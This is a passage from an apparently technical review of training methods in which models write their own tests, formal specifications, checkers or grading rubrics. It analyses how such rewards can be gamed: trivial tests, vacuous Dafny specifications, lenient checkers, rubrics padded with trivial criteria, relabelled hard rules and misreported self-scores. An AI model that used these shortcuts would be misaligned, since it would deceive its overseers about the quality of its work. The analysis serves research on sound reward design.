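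However, the tests can be useful even if they stay fixed. When the researchers trained a new code model with a fixed set of tests from the trained test model, it scored 56.75, within 0.2 points of the full method and above the 56.23 reached with the dataset's own tests.

### Would one model collude with itself?

None of these experiments measured self-collusion. Measuring it would have required letting a single model read its own programs while writing the tests, and checking whether the tests became easier. The researchers withheld the programs in their single-model baseline to prevent this, so the baseline could not show whether self-collusion would otherwise have occurred.

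As evidence, *Code-A1* cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024), which studied reward tampering, where a model interferes with the process that scores it. In one stage, a model could edit the rubric for its own task. Changing a rubric to hide unfinished work is more blatant than writing an easy test when asked for a test, but it is a different act, so it doesn't establish how a model would test its own code.

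The incentive to collude also depends on how training assigns rewards. If one reward covers both the program and its tests, as in Think-with-Rubrics, a high score for passing can outweigh a penalty for weak testing. If training compares test suites only with other test suites, a trivial suite gets a low advantage no matter how well the programs did. A single model could therefore have opposed rewards for writing programs and writing tests without an obvious incentive to collude, although both roles would still share weights.

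The experiments did measure a simpler failure. With $\alpha$ set to 1, the test model was rewarded only for valid tests, and it settled on trivial ones because their answers are the easiest to predict. These tests inflated the code model's scores, even though the test model was a separate model that earned no reward from the code model's success. With $\alpha$ set to 0, training became unstable and the test score fell to 3.94, roughly half that of the full method.

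Code-A1's checks need a reference solution for every question, which the paper lists as a limitation. The paper suggests that agreement among several programs might replace the reference, but doesn't test this. Agreement would be a weaker check, because programs from the same model may share a mistake.

### Specifications that any program satisfies

Formal verification replaces tests with proof. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a programmer writes a specification for each function, with a precondition that the input must meet and a postcondition that the output must meet. The verifier tries to prove that the code satisfies the specification for every allowed input. The proof covers far more inputs than a handful of tests can, but it establishes little if the specification is too weak. The postcondition `ensures true` is always true, so every program satisfies it.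 The precondition `requires false` has the same effect because it allows no inputs.

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) trains models to write specifications for existing programs. The program is fixed, so the model can raise its reward only through the specification it writes. The verifier has to be able to prove that specification, and a weaker one is easier to prove.

They give the example of a function that returns the largest number in a list. A specification might require only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list. A correct program meets this requirement, but so does one that returns 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. The verifier checks that the specification allows everything the program does, $[\![P]\!]\subseteq[\![S]\!]$, but not that it allows nothing else, $[\![S]\!]\subseteq[\![P]\!]$.

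SpecRL estimates the missing half with tests that have impossible outputs. It creates each test by running the program on an input and replacing the result with a wrong value. For the list above, the right answer is 5 and the wrong values could be 14, 100 and 3. A fourth test uses an empty list and replaces the program's result of −1 with 99. The weak specification rejects only the 3, because it applies only to non-empty lists and allows any large enough number. A better specification also requires the result to be in the list, and it rejects three of the four.

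The reward is the sum of four parts:

| Requirement | Reward |
|---|---|
| The output contains usable Dafny code | 0.05 |
| The code compiles | 0.15 |
| The verifier proves the specification | 0.30 |
| The specification rejects impossible outputs | 0.50 × share rejected |

Even with these tests, an empty specification would earn 0.50 for compiling and passing the verifier, while a serious attempt that compiled but could not be verified would earn only 0.20. SpecRL therefore gives no reward to a specification with a clause such as `ensures true` or `requires false`. It also gives no reward if the model alters the program or adds an `assume` statement, which tells the verifier to accept a claim without proof.

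Huang and colleagues introduced the ban because they feared that the model would learn to prefer empty specifications. Their ablations removed other parts of the reward, so they don't show how much the ban matters. When they removed the tests with impossible outputs, a 1.5B model's specifications rejected 19.1% of such outputs, compared with 22.2% with the full reward and 17.8% before reinforcement learning. The specifications were therefore less precise than with the full reward, but no emptier than before training.

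Removing the reward for verification caused the opposite problem. The specifications then rejected 29.4% of impossible outputs, but the verifier could prove fewer specifications than before reinforcement learning. A postcondition that was always false would reject every impossible output, along with every correct one. The proof blocks the shortcut of writing specifications that are too strict, and the tests block the shortcut of writing ones that are too loose.

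An earlier method, *Re:Form* (2025), compares each new specification with a reference written by Claude and rewards it for being at least as strong. A model therefore gains nothing by writing an empty specification, as long as the reference is any good. But Huang and colleagues describe a search function whose reference specification didn't cover cases where the function fails to find an item. The reference rejected only two of eight impossible outputs. A model trained with this kind of reward wrote a specification that rejected five. That already earned the full reward, so a stronger specification would not have earned more. The specification from SpecRL's model rejected all eight.

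In the larger comparison, a 7B model trained with SpecRL rejected 24.3% of impossible outputs, compared with 17.6% for one trained with the reference-based reward. However, the verifier could prove only 10.4% of the SpecRL model's attempts.

Models can also exploit weak specifications that they are given rather than write themselves. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs that meet given Dafny specifications. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and gave the model several attempts at each problem, with feedback from the verifier. The pass rate on the remaining tasks rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two runs used different tasks and methods, so the gap between 58.1%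 and 31.1% doesn't measure how much of the first result came from cheating.

*ExVerus* (2026) found the same weakness in a set of verification tasks for Verus, a tool for checking Rust programs. Many tasks had preconditions or postconditions that were always true. The researchers asked a language model five times, with slightly different prompts, whether each specification made its task trivial, and took the majority answer. Removing the trivial tasks left only 67. This screening is easy to add, but it relies on a model's judgement, whereas SpecRL's tests run automatically once they exist.

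### Tasks that come with their own checkers

A model can also invent whole tasks for itself, each with a program that checks whether the model succeeded. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that use tools, such as customer service systems that look up and change orders. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, first explores the tools and then writes an instruction, a checker, an example solution and three failure cases, which are attempts the checker should reject. The same model then tries the tasks and trains on its successful attempts.

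To weed out impossible tasks, the system discarded any task whose example solution failed the checker. Zhou and colleagues looked at 50 attempts on the remaining tasks and found fewer impossible tasks but more false successes, where the checker accepted an attempt that had not carried out the instruction. Some checkers accepted attempts in which the agent had done nothing.

Filtering made this worse because a lenient checker accepts almost any example solution, including a bad one. Suppose that 4 out of 100 checkers accept everything, and that only 6 of the other 96 accept the example solution. Ten tasks survive the filter and four of them have useless checkers, so the share of useless checkers rises from 4% to 40%. These numbers are invented, and the paper's own filter was applied to a different mix.

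With the failure cases, the system kept a task only if its checker accepted the example solution and rejected all three failures. No false successes remained in the sample of 50, but the share of generated tasks that passed every filter fell from 9.5% to 5.2%. Many of the surviving tasks were still unfair to the agent, mostly because the instructions left out information it needed, such as which order to return.

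Training on these tasks raised the model's average success rate on four existing sets of tasks from 12.0% to 23.5%. An earlier method, in which the same model proposed tasks and judged the results without a checker, reached only 12.9%. In that method the model also wrote its tasks without exploring the tools first, so the checkers may not explain the whole difference.

A fixed copy of the model wrote the tasks and received no reward for lenient checkers, but selection alone was enough to favour them. A developer who filters self-written rubrics by whether the model's own answer passes could expect the same effect, even if the rubric writer is never trained.

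*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) also trains the task writer. One agent plants bugs in real software and writes a patch that weakens the existing tests, and a second agent tries to fix the bugs. The system runs each task through a series of checks before the second agent sees it. One check requires that some tests that fail on the buggy code pass after the patch weakens them. The first agent's reward depends on these checks and on how the second agent does, so it cannot earn its reward just by claiming that its bug is valid.

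### Without a reward for leniency, checkers tend to be too strict

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, found that models wrote overly strict checkers, rather than lenient ones, when they had no stake in whether a solution passed. They asked 19 models to write checkers for 222 agent tasks and ran the checkers on 4,993 hidden solutions, some valid and some not. Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. The best model overall, GPT-6 Astra, accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones.

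Checkers that rejected everything accounted for 87.9% to 96.0% of the rejected valid solutions in the records of nine models that Yin and colleagues examined more closely. In one banking task, Astra left a harmless database query that the task allowed out of its list of permitted actions, so its checker rejected all nine valid solutions. Astra had tested the checker on its own solution, but that solution also lacked the query, and Astra never confirmed that any complete solution would pass.

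This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that few of the checkers were too lenient before they filtered their tasks. But if training also rewarded the policy for satisfying its own checkers, it would reinforce the few lenient ones, just as it reinforces easy rubrics.

Checkers from established benchmarks can also accept wrong solutions or reject valid ones. Yin and colleagues dropped 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, because its software counted skipped tests as passes. *Veritas* (2026) describes similar problems with SWE-bench, in which models fix bugs in real software. Developers who screened 1,699 of its tasks flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks chosen for a cleaned-up version still included 26 whose tests accepted wrong fixes.

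Yin and colleagues recommend testing each checker on a correct solution and on other solutions the task permits. That would expose a checker that rejects everything, while failure cases like those of Zhou and colleagues expose one that accepts everything. Both checks need solutions whose quality is known. Programmers can often get these from a reference program or a trusted set of tests, but a model writing a rubric for an open-ended question usually has neither.

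## Format rewards and limits on the number of criteria

A program can check a rubric's form without a reference solution. It can confirm that the output contains a rubric, count the criteria and compare their weights. Developers use such checks because they take almost no compute. Think-with-Rubrics relies heavily on one because it rewards the policy for meeting criteria that the policy has just written.

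### How Think-with-Rubrics scores an output

Yu and colleagues train Qwen3-8B-Base to write a rubric between one pair of tags and an answer between another. The model labels each criterion as a hard rule (an explicit requirement of the task) or a principle (a general quality such as concision). In their example, a user asks for advice on writing an essay about college life and wants the answer in English, in capital letters and in no more than 30 words. The model writes four hard rules for these demands and two principles, that the answer should be concise and that it should address the request. It then gives a 16-word answer in capitals.

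The training prompts come from OpenRubrics, a dataset that supplies a golden rubric for each prompt. About 20% of the base model's outputs broke the required format, so Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 5,000 outputs from Gemini-2.5-Flash. The policy therefore also starts out imitating a stronger model's rubrics, before any reward for easy criteria applies.

A separate grader then checks each answer against both rubrics. Hard rules count double. If a rubric $r$ has $n_h$ hard rules and $n_p$ principles, and the answer $y$ meets $m_h$ and $m_p$ of them, the score is

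$$S(y,r)=\frac{2m_h+m_p}{2n_h+n_p}$$

With $r^*$ for the golden rubric and $\hat r$ for the self-written one, the reward is

$$R=0.3\,S(y,r^*)+0.5\,S(y,\hat r)+0.2\,F$$

The format reward $F$ is zero if a program cannot extract both a rubric and an answer from the output. Otherwise it depends only on the number of criteria, $n$:

$$F=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{|n-10|}{5}\right)$$

Yu and colleagues took the range from the golden rubrics, 99.61% of which have between 5 and 15 criteria. The mean is 8.66 and the most common number is 10. The format reward is 1 at ten criteria and drops by 0.2 for each criterion more or fewer, so it is zero at 5 and 15, although both are normal lengths in the dataset. The six-criterion rubric in the essay example would get a format reward of 0.2.

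### What the format reward changes

The paper doesn't work out what different rubrics would earn. The calculations here and under the next heading are an analysis of its formula, using its weights and invented scores. Suppose the golden score stays at 0.8 whatever rubric the policy writes, and the answer always meets trivial criteria. Three possible rubrics would then earn:

| Self-written rubric | Golden score | Self-written score | Format | Total |
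|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten serious criteria, score 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| One trivial criterion | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Ten trivial criteria | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.94 |

Without the format reward, the single trivial criterion would score higher, 0.74 to 0.64. The format reward reverses that result, as Yu and colleagues intended. But ten trivial criteria score higher than both alternatives and are almost as easy to write as one.

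Even the protection against a single trivial criterion depends on how well the answer does on the serious rubric. If its score there is $s$, the serious rubric wins only when $0.5s+0.2F>0.5$, or $s>1-0.4F$:

| Number of serious criteria | Format reward | Score needed to beat one trivial criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | above 0.60 |
| 9 or 11 | 0.8 | above 0.68 |
| 8 or 12 | 0.6 | above 0.76 |
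| 7 or 13 | 0.4 | above 0.84 |
| 6 or 14 | 0.2 | above 0.92 |
| 5 or 15 | 0 | impossible |

Before reinforcement learning, Yu and colleagues found that the policy scored 0.589 against its own rubrics on IFEval and 0.602 on IFBench, two instruction-following benchmarks. If scores on the training prompts were similar, a single trivial criterion would have earned about the same reward as ten serious ones at the start of training, and a higher reward than eight.

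A policy can only learn from outputs it samples, though, and one that has just learned to imitate Gemini's rubrics may never write a one-criterion rubric. It is more likely to drift by small changes, and the format reward discourages deleting a criterion but not replacing it with a trivial one. If a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria with an average chance of 0.8 of being met, deleting one lowers the format part of the reward by 0.04. If the answer meets that criterion with probability $p$, deletion raises the self-written part of the reward by $0.5(0.8-p)/9$, which exceeds 0.04 only if $p$ is below 0.08. Replacing the criterion with a trivial one raises the self-written part by $0.05(1-p)$ and leaves the format part unchanged. For a criterion that the answer meets half the time, deletion would lower the total reward by 0.023 and replacement would raise it by 0.025.

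The format reward also has less influence once the policy has learned to write ten criteria. Yu and colleagues train with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, so if every rollout in a group earns the full 0.2, that reward cancels out and only the golden and self-written scores affect the advantages.

The golden score could also offer some protection, because the policy reads its rubric while writing the answer, and a trivial rubric might lead to a worse answer. But the golden score has a weight of only 0.3, so it would have to fall from 0.8 to below 0.47 to cancel the 0.10 lead that ten trivial criteria have.

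Yu and colleagues assume that if answers score well on both rubrics, the self-written rubric will come to resemble the golden one. A self-written rubric of ten trivial criteria is a counterexample, because an answer that meets the golden rubric will also meet those criteria. The golden score can still improve the self-written rubric by reinforcing rubrics that help the policy write better answers, but it doesn't directly constrain what the rubric contains.

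A stricter rule could remove the single-criterion shortcut. If the self-written score counted only when the rubric had an acceptable number of criteria, one trivial criterion would earn 0.24 instead of 0.74, but ten trivial criteria would still earn 0.94.

### Padding and hard rules

The format reward's peak at ten criteria gives the policy a new reason to write trivial ones. Suppose a prompt needs only eight serious criteria and the answer scores 0.8 on them, for a total reward of 0.76. If the policy adds two trivial criteria, the self-written score rises to 0.84 and the format reward to 1, for a total of 0.86. The format reward accounts for 0.08 of that 0.10 gain. A flat reward for 5 to 15 criteria would remove this incentive to pad, while still discouraging a rubric with a single criterion.

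The policy can also exploit the double weight for hard rules, because it decides which of its own criteria are hard rules. Suppose an answer always meets five of its ten criteria and meets each of the other five 60% of the time. Labelling the five demanding criteria as hard rules gives an expected score of 0.73, while labelling the five easy ones gives 0.87. The switch adds 0.067 to the reward without changing the answer or the wording of any criterion.

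Easy criteria may often be hard rules. In the essay example, "The response must be in English" is a hard rule that almost any reply to that user would meet.

When Yu and colleagues repeated the training with equal weights for hard rules and principles, the average score on IFEval and IFBench fell from 45.22 to 44.60. They don't report how the labels changed during training, so it isn't known whether the policy learned to exploit them.

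### Results of training

The runs used different combinations of the golden and self-written scores. The first three columns of numbers are benchmarks of instruction following, and the fourth is their average. The last column is the accuracy of a separate judge guided by the policy's rubrics:

| Rubrics used in the reward | IFEval | IFBench | InfoBench | Average | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
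| None (after warm-up) | 61.00 | 19.05 | 79.60 | 53.22 | 71.74 |
| Golden only | 64.87 | 23.13 | 82.44 | 56.81 | 74.55 |
| Self-written only | 64.69 | 25.85 | 80.98 | 57.17 | 68.13 |
| Both | 65.61 | 24.83 | 83.20 | 57.88 | 73.63 |

Training on self-written rubrics alone scored 0.36 points higher than training on golden rubrics alone. The lead comes entirely from IFBench; golden rubrics did better on the other two benchmarks. Without repeated runs to measure how much the results vary, the two are best treated as equal.

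Much of the method's advantage seems to come from having the policy write a rubric before it answers. When Yu and colleagues had the policy think freely before answering and trained it on golden rubrics, it averaged 54.01. When it wrote a rubric first, with the reward still based on golden rubrics, it averaged 56.81. Adding its score on its own rubric to the reward raised the average to 57.88. So 2.80 of the 3.87 points gained came without any reward for meeting self-written criteria, and therefore without an incentive to make them easy.

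That division doesn't hold for a smaller model. When Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on golden rubrics, it averaged 39.05 on IFEval and IFBench with free thinking and 39.55 when it wrote a rubric first. Training on both golden and self-written rubrics gave 41.48, and training on self-written rubrics alone gave 43.21. Yu and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to follow their own rubrics, so they gain more from a reward for doing so.

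The policy does not seem to have collapsed into writing only trivial criteria. If it had, its answers would have met nearly all of them. After training on self-written rubrics alone, its self-scores were only 69.00 out of 100 on IFEval and 75.45 on IFBench. The policy trained on golden rubrics alone, which got no reward for meeting its own criteria, had almost the same self-scores (68.70 and 75.12). In the run with both rubrics, the self-written rubrics averaged 231 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than a single short criterion needs.

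These self-scores also weaken the paper's account of why self-written rubrics help. Yu and colleagues say the self-written score makes answers more consistent with the policy's own criteria, and they cite an average rise of 14 points, but golden rubrics alone produced a rise of more than 12.

The paper reports no run without the format reward, so it is impossible to tell whether that reward prevented a collapse. The additional experiments instead vary the balance between the golden and self-written scores, the weight of hard rules and the size of the model. Yu and colleagues don't say explicitly whether the runs with only one kind of rubric kept the format reward, but they describe the fully self-supervised version as setting the golden weight to zero, which would leave the format reward in place.

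The lack of a collapse could also be due to the warm-up or to the short training, in which the policy saw at most 3,840 of the 27,000 training prompts. The paper doesn't report how the number of criteria changed during training, which would at least have shown whether the policy moved towards ten.

One of the additional experiments suggests a precaution, which is to give the golden score more weight than the self-written score. The main setting weights them 3:5, and reversing this to 5:3 lowered the benchmark average from 57.88 to 57.10. If the format reward kept its weight of 0.2, the reversal would also have lowered the score that ten serious criteria need to beat one trivial criterion, from 0.60 to 0.33. The lead of ten trivial criteria over ten serious ones would have fallen from 0.10 to 0.06, and any loss in the golden score, now weighted at 0.5, would have reduced it further. These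 changes seem worth the loss of less than a point on the benchmarks.

### What the fall in judge accuracy means

The judge accuracy in the previous table is an average over the five parts of RewardBench 2:

| Rubrics used in the reward | Factuality | Focus | Safety | Maths | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after warm-up) | 72.42 | 90.51 | 66.22 | 72.68 | 56.88 |
| Golden only | 75.37 | 90.71 | 59.33 | 79.23 | 68.12 |
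| Self-written only | 65.05 | 82.63 | 58.44 | 77.05 | 57.50 |
| Both | 74.32 | 89.90 | 61.11 | 80.33 | 62.50 |

Training on self-written rubrics alone lowered accuracy by seven to eight points on factuality, focus and safety. It raised accuracy in maths and barely changed it on precise instructions, the part closest to the training task. Safety fell almost as much with golden rubrics, so the self-written score can't fully explain that loss. Factuality and focus didn't fall with golden rubrics alone, so their losses are stronger evidence that the self-written score caused harm.

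The self-written rubrics became worse guides for a judge, but not necessarily because they became easier to satisfy. The judge's accuracy would also fall if the criteria had become too narrow, too strict or wrong. Yu and colleagues think the rubrics turned into cues for the policy's own writing, which could help it remember instructions without helping a judge compare other models' answers. The paper doesn't report the judge's accuracy without a rubric, so it's unclear whether these rubrics were worse than having none.

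More importantly, the test could easily miss padding. If a rubric contains five good criteria and five trivial ones, both answers will usually meet the trivial ones, and the judge can still pick the better answer using the other five. Judge accuracy could therefore stay high while the policy pads its rubrics to ten criteria, as the format reward encourages. The 73.63 for the run with both rubrics doesn't rule this out.

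### Size rules in other methods

Other methods limit the form or size of what a model writes in different ways:

| Rule | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Think-with-Rubrics: format reward that peaks at ten criteria | Most very short or very long rubrics | Ten trivial criteria, and padding up to ten |
| EvoRubric: penalty above ten criteria | Long lists | A single criterion, or ten trivial ones |
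| EvoRubric: −2 for malformed output | Output that a program can't read | Any readable rubric |
| EvoRubric: penalty for uniform weights | The same weight on most criteria | Arbitrary differences in weight |
| Code-A1: exactly five tests | Suites with one test or a flood of tests | Five trivial tests |
| RLCER: reward for readable output | Output that a program can't read | Any readable rubric |

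RLCER is the method from Sheng and colleagues that rewards criteria for predicting correct answers.

In EvoRubric, Guan and colleagues have the policy write extra criteria to add to a fixed base rubric. For $K$ new criteria, the count penalty is

$$p_{\text{num}}=\min\left(1,\;\max\left(0,\;\frac{K-10}{10}\right)\right)$$

The penalty is 0.2 for twelve criteria and 1 for twenty or more. There is no minimum, and the writer is instructed to return an empty list if the existing criteria already cover everything. Allowing an empty list is safer here than it would be in Think-with-Rubrics, because the answer is still graded against the base rubric of two to eight criteria.

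However, the rest of the reward works against that instruction. The writer earns up to 1 for the share of its criteria that pass a validity check, and up to 2 more for criteria that separate the answers and agree with other rubrics. An empty list earns 0 and a single valid criterion earns at least 1, so training pushes the writer to add something even when nothing is missing. Because these rewards are based on shares, one good criterion can earn as much as ten, so the writer has little reason to include a useful criterion that might fail the check.

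The penalty for uniform weights applies to rubrics with three or more criteria. If $f$ is the share of criteria that have the most common weight, ignoring plus and minus signs, the penalty is

$$0.5\,\max\left(0,\;\frac{f-0.6}{0.4}\right)$$

A rubric that gives all ten criteria a weight of 5 loses 0.5. If eight of the ten share a weight, it loses 0.25. A writer can avoid the penalty by giving five criteria a weight of 5 and the other five a weight of 6, even if those weights don't reflect how important the criteria are.

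The −2 for malformed output is much harsher than the zero in Think-with-Rubrics. Guan and colleagues compare four rubrics for each prompt. If three readable ones earned 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 and the fourth was malformed, GRPO would give the readable rubrics advantages of about 0.47, 0.58 and 0.69, so training would reinforce even the weakest of them. If the three were compared only with each other, their advantages would be −1.22, 0 and 1.22. A large penalty helps the model learn the format quickly, but as long as malformed outputs are common, it also shrinks the differences in advantage between better and worse readable rubrics.

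EvoRubric also penalises text longer than 4,096 tokens, far more than ten short criteria would use. None of the paper's ablations removes any of these penalties, but one shows that they achieve little by themselves. When Guan and colleagues removed the validity check, human annotators judged 39% of the criteria in the final store invalid, compared with 5% in the full system.

In Code-A1, Wang and colleagues require exactly five tests in each suite, to keep the test model from settling on a single test or writing many to exploit the reward. Their prompt asks for eight and warns that only the first few will count, so the system presumably keeps the first five. The system also rejects exact repeats, but `sort([1]) == [1]` and `sort([2]) == [2]` would count as two different tests although they check almost the same thing.

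Code-A1 also provides the most direct evidence that requiring a fixed number of checks doesn't keep a model from writing easy ones. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the test model only for valid tests, it ended up writing trivial ones, even though the required number hadn't changed.

In RLCER, Sheng and colleagues give the rubric writer a reward of 1 if its output has the correct format and 0 if it doesn't. They prompt it for 5 to 15 criteria but don't say whether a rubric outside that range loses the reward. Once nearly every output has the correct format, nearly all get the same reward, so it has little effect on what the rubric writer learns. Consistent with this, when they trained it with only the format reward, its criteria became no better at predicting correct answers.

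An appendix describes another format rule, about difficulty. Sheng and colleagues used a larger model, Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking, to write examples for the warm-up. When given a question and an answer, the model wrote only criteria that the answer already reflected. So they told it to write rubrics on which that answer would score below the midpoint of the possible range, and they added this requirement to the format reward.

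One rubric in the paper has three merits worth 3 points each and two faults worth −4 and −2. Scores can range from −6 to 9, so the midpoint is 1.5. An answer with one of the merits and neither fault would score 3, which is above the midpoint, so the rubric would fail the requirement. A rubric of ten trivial criteria would also fail, because the answer would get full marks. Unlike a limit on the number of criteria, this rule would reject the rubric that gets the highest reward in Think-with-Rubrics.

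The rule has two weaknesses. The writer states the answer's score in the same output as the rubric, and the paper doesn't mention a separate check of that score, so the writer could report a low one. It could also add criteria that no answer can meet, which would keep the score below the midpoint without making the rubric more useful. Sheng and colleagues used the rule to select 20,000 warm-up examples, but they don't make clear whether it still applied during reinforcement learning.

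## Rewarding only criteria that predict correct answers

A rule about form can't ensure that a criterion measures anything useful. RLCER (Sheng et al., February 2026) checks this with maths problems whose answers are known. A criterion counts only if the rollouts that meet it are more likely than others to reach the right answer. The writer earns its reward for criteria that count, whether or not many rollouts meet them.

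The criteria apply to the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Training on correctness alone gives two rollouts with the same answer the same reward, even if the model reasoned soundly in one and took a shortcut that happened to work in the other. Sheng and colleagues wanted to use the criteria to tell such rollouts apart.

### How a criterion comes to count

One model acts as both reasoner and rubric writer, using a different prompt for each role. The reasoner generates eight rollouts for each problem, and the writer reads each rollout and produces a rubric, so each problem gets eight rubrics. Each criterion in a rubric describes either a merit, worth 1 to 5 points, or a fault, worth −1 to −5. The writer's prompt covers planning, error checking, clarity, focus and anything specific to the problem, but doesn't include the correct answer. A frozen 4B grader then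 checks every criterion against all eight rollouts.

For each criterion, let $v$ be 1 for a rollout that meets it and 0 otherwise, and let $z$ be 1 for a rollout with the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The criterion counts if $v$ varies between rollouts and its correlation with $z$ is above 0.2:

$$\mathrm{corr}(v,z)=\frac{\overline{vz}-\bar v\,\bar z}{\sqrt{\bar v(1-\bar v)\,\bar z(1-\bar z)}}>0.2$$

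Here $\bar v$ is the share of rollouts that meet the criterion, $\bar z$ is the share that are correct, and $\overline{vz}$ is the share that do both.

Suppose four of the eight rollouts are correct, and one invented rubric gives these results:

| Criterion | Points | Correct rollouts that meet it | Wrong rollouts that meet it | Correlation | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the result by a second method | 3 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.77 | yes |
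| Lists all the cases before counting | 2 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.50 | yes |
| Uses numbered steps | 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 | no |
| Keeps to its first approach | 1 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | −0.50 | no |
| Addresses the question | 3 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | undefined | no |

For the first criterion, the formula gives $(0.5-0.625\times0.5)/\sqrt{0.625\times0.375\times0.25}$, or about 0.77. All eight rollouts meet the last criterion, so its scores have no variance and RLCER discards it.

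The writer's reward is the share of its criteria that count, here two out of five or 0.4, plus 1 for correct formatting. In RLCER, "Addresses the question" lowers that share, although it would have been an ideal criterion for a policy that is rewarded more when its criteria are met.

To reward the reasoner, RLCER adds up the points a rollout earns on the criteria that count and rescales the total to between 0 and 1. It then adds 1 for a correct answer or subtracts 1 for a wrong one. If only the first two criteria above counted, a correct rollout that met both would earn 2, and a correct one that met only the first would earn 1.6. A wrong rollout that met both would earn 0, the most a wrong rollout can earn. A correct rollout always earns at least 1, so well-presented reasoning can't lift a wrong answer above a right one.

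Each rubric follows a different rollout, so the rubrics don't share a prompt and GRPO can't compare them as a group. Sheng and colleagues instead used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), in which a second network predicts the reward as a baseline. They computed the advantages for the two roles separately, so a high score for the reasoner doesn't reinforce the rubric.

### Results against training on correctness alone

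Sheng and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on about 17,000 maths problems for up to 1,500 steps. Both first went through a warm-up on examples from a stronger model. The comparison runs started from the same point but rewarded only correct answers. AIME and AMC are maths competitions, and the other benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning in other fields:

| Benchmark | 4B, correctness only | 4B, RLCER | 8B, correctness only | 8B, RLCER |
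|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 29.38 | 29.38 | 34.79 | 37.50 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.21 | 30.63 | 32.50 | 33.33 |
| AMC 2023 | 79.53 | 81.88 | 84.53 | 86.41 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 44.16 | 44.91 | 46.56 | 48.77 |
| SuperGPQA, engineering | 39.75 | 40.19 | 42.94 | 45.00 |
| SuperGPQA, medicine | 28.50 | 31.63 | 38.31 | 36.50 |
| SuperGPQA, science | 42.88 | 41.81 | 48.81 | 50.25 |

RLCER scored higher in eleven of the fourteen comparisons. It tied on AIME 2024 with the 4B model and lost on science with the 4B model and on medicine with the 8B model. On the method's project page, Sheng, Ma and colleagues claim that it "consistently outperforms" training on correctness. In the paper, they write that it does so on average, which fits the table better.

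The average gain was 0.9 points for the 4B model and 1.3 for the 8B model. Training on correctness alone had already added 12.3 and 11.3 points to the scores after warm-up, so the criteria contributed a small part of the total improvement. The gain may also be partly chance, and the paper reports no repeated training runs. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so the largest gain for the 8B model, 2.71 points, is less than one question. On the 100 medicine questions, RLCER gained 3.13 points at one size and lost 1.81 at the other.

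RLCER also needs more computation per step. Li and colleagues count eight rubrics and 64 grader calls per problem, compared with one rubric and eight calls for their own method, EvoLM. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge the longer training time, but they compare methods at the same number of steps, not the same amount of computation.

### Criteria that go stale

The most informative experiment is the 8B run in which the writer received only its format reward. The writer's criteria became no better at predicting correct answers, but the reasoner's score on them rose. With the full reward, the reasoner's score on the criteria fell while its maths improved. The full method also ended with better maths results than the format-only version, which still beat training on correctness alone.

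The score climbed in that run, but nothing rewarded the writer for making its criteria easier. Any well-formatted rubric earned the same reward, and the reasoner's success didn't count towards the writer's advantage. The filter also discarded criteria that all eight rollouts met, so fully trivial criteria couldn't have raised the score.

A better explanation is that the writer kept producing much the same kind of criterion while the reasoner, which was rewarded for meeting the criteria, learned to meet them. Because both roles share weights, the writer could still have drifted towards easier criteria by accident. Grading early rollouts on late criteria would help show whether this happened, but Sheng and colleagues don't report such a test. Their experiment is good evidence that a writer needs some incentive to adapt its criteria as the reasoner improves. It doesn't show how well RLCER would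 work if the writer had an incentive to make criteria easy, because no version of RLCER creates that incentive.

### The "rubric only" run still used known answers

In another experiment, Sheng and colleagues removed the reward for correct answers and rewarded the reasoner only for its criteria. Accuracy on AMC 2023 and AIME 2025 still rose. When they replaced the criteria reward with random numbers between 0 and 1, accuracy didn't improve, and it dropped suddenly after about 200 steps. They conclude that self-written criteria can give a reliable signal without an outcome reward.

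However, the filter still used the known answers to decide which criteria counted. A positive correlation means a larger share of correct rollouts than of wrong ones met the criterion. Any criterion that adds points and passes the filter therefore gives correct rollouts more points on average, within the same group of eight that RLCER used to select it.

This would happen even with meaningless criteria. Suppose the grader tossed a coin for every verdict, and four of the eight rollouts were correct. About 36% of the criteria would pass the filter. On average, the grader would have marked 69% of the correct rollouts and 31% of the wrong ones as meeting those criteria, only because the filter selected for that difference. Training on them would favour correct answers, though less directly than an ordinary correctness reward.

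The random-number control doesn't test for this, because those numbers never went through the filter. A better control would filter random verdicts and train on whatever passed. Without that control, the experiment shows that filtered criteria carry a useful signal, but not how much of it comes from the criteria and how much from the answers.

### What can pass the filter

The paper tests none of the weaknesses described from here to the end of the discussion of all-correct groups. They follow from its formulas.

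With eight rollouts, the 0.2 threshold is weak. When half the rollouts are correct, a criterion passes whenever more correct rollouts than wrong ones meet it. Even a nearly trivial criterion that every rollout meets except one with a wrong answer has a correlation of 0.38. If each rollout has a 99% chance of meeting a criterion, whether or not its answer is correct, the criterion passes about 4% of the time. At 90%, it passes 24% of the time. So the filter removes most trivial criteria but is much less effective against easy ones that rollouts occasionally miss. Sampling more rollouts would help. If each rollout has a 50% chance of meeting a criterion regardless of correctness, the criterion passes 36% of the time with eight rollouts and 23% with sixteen, again with half of them correct.

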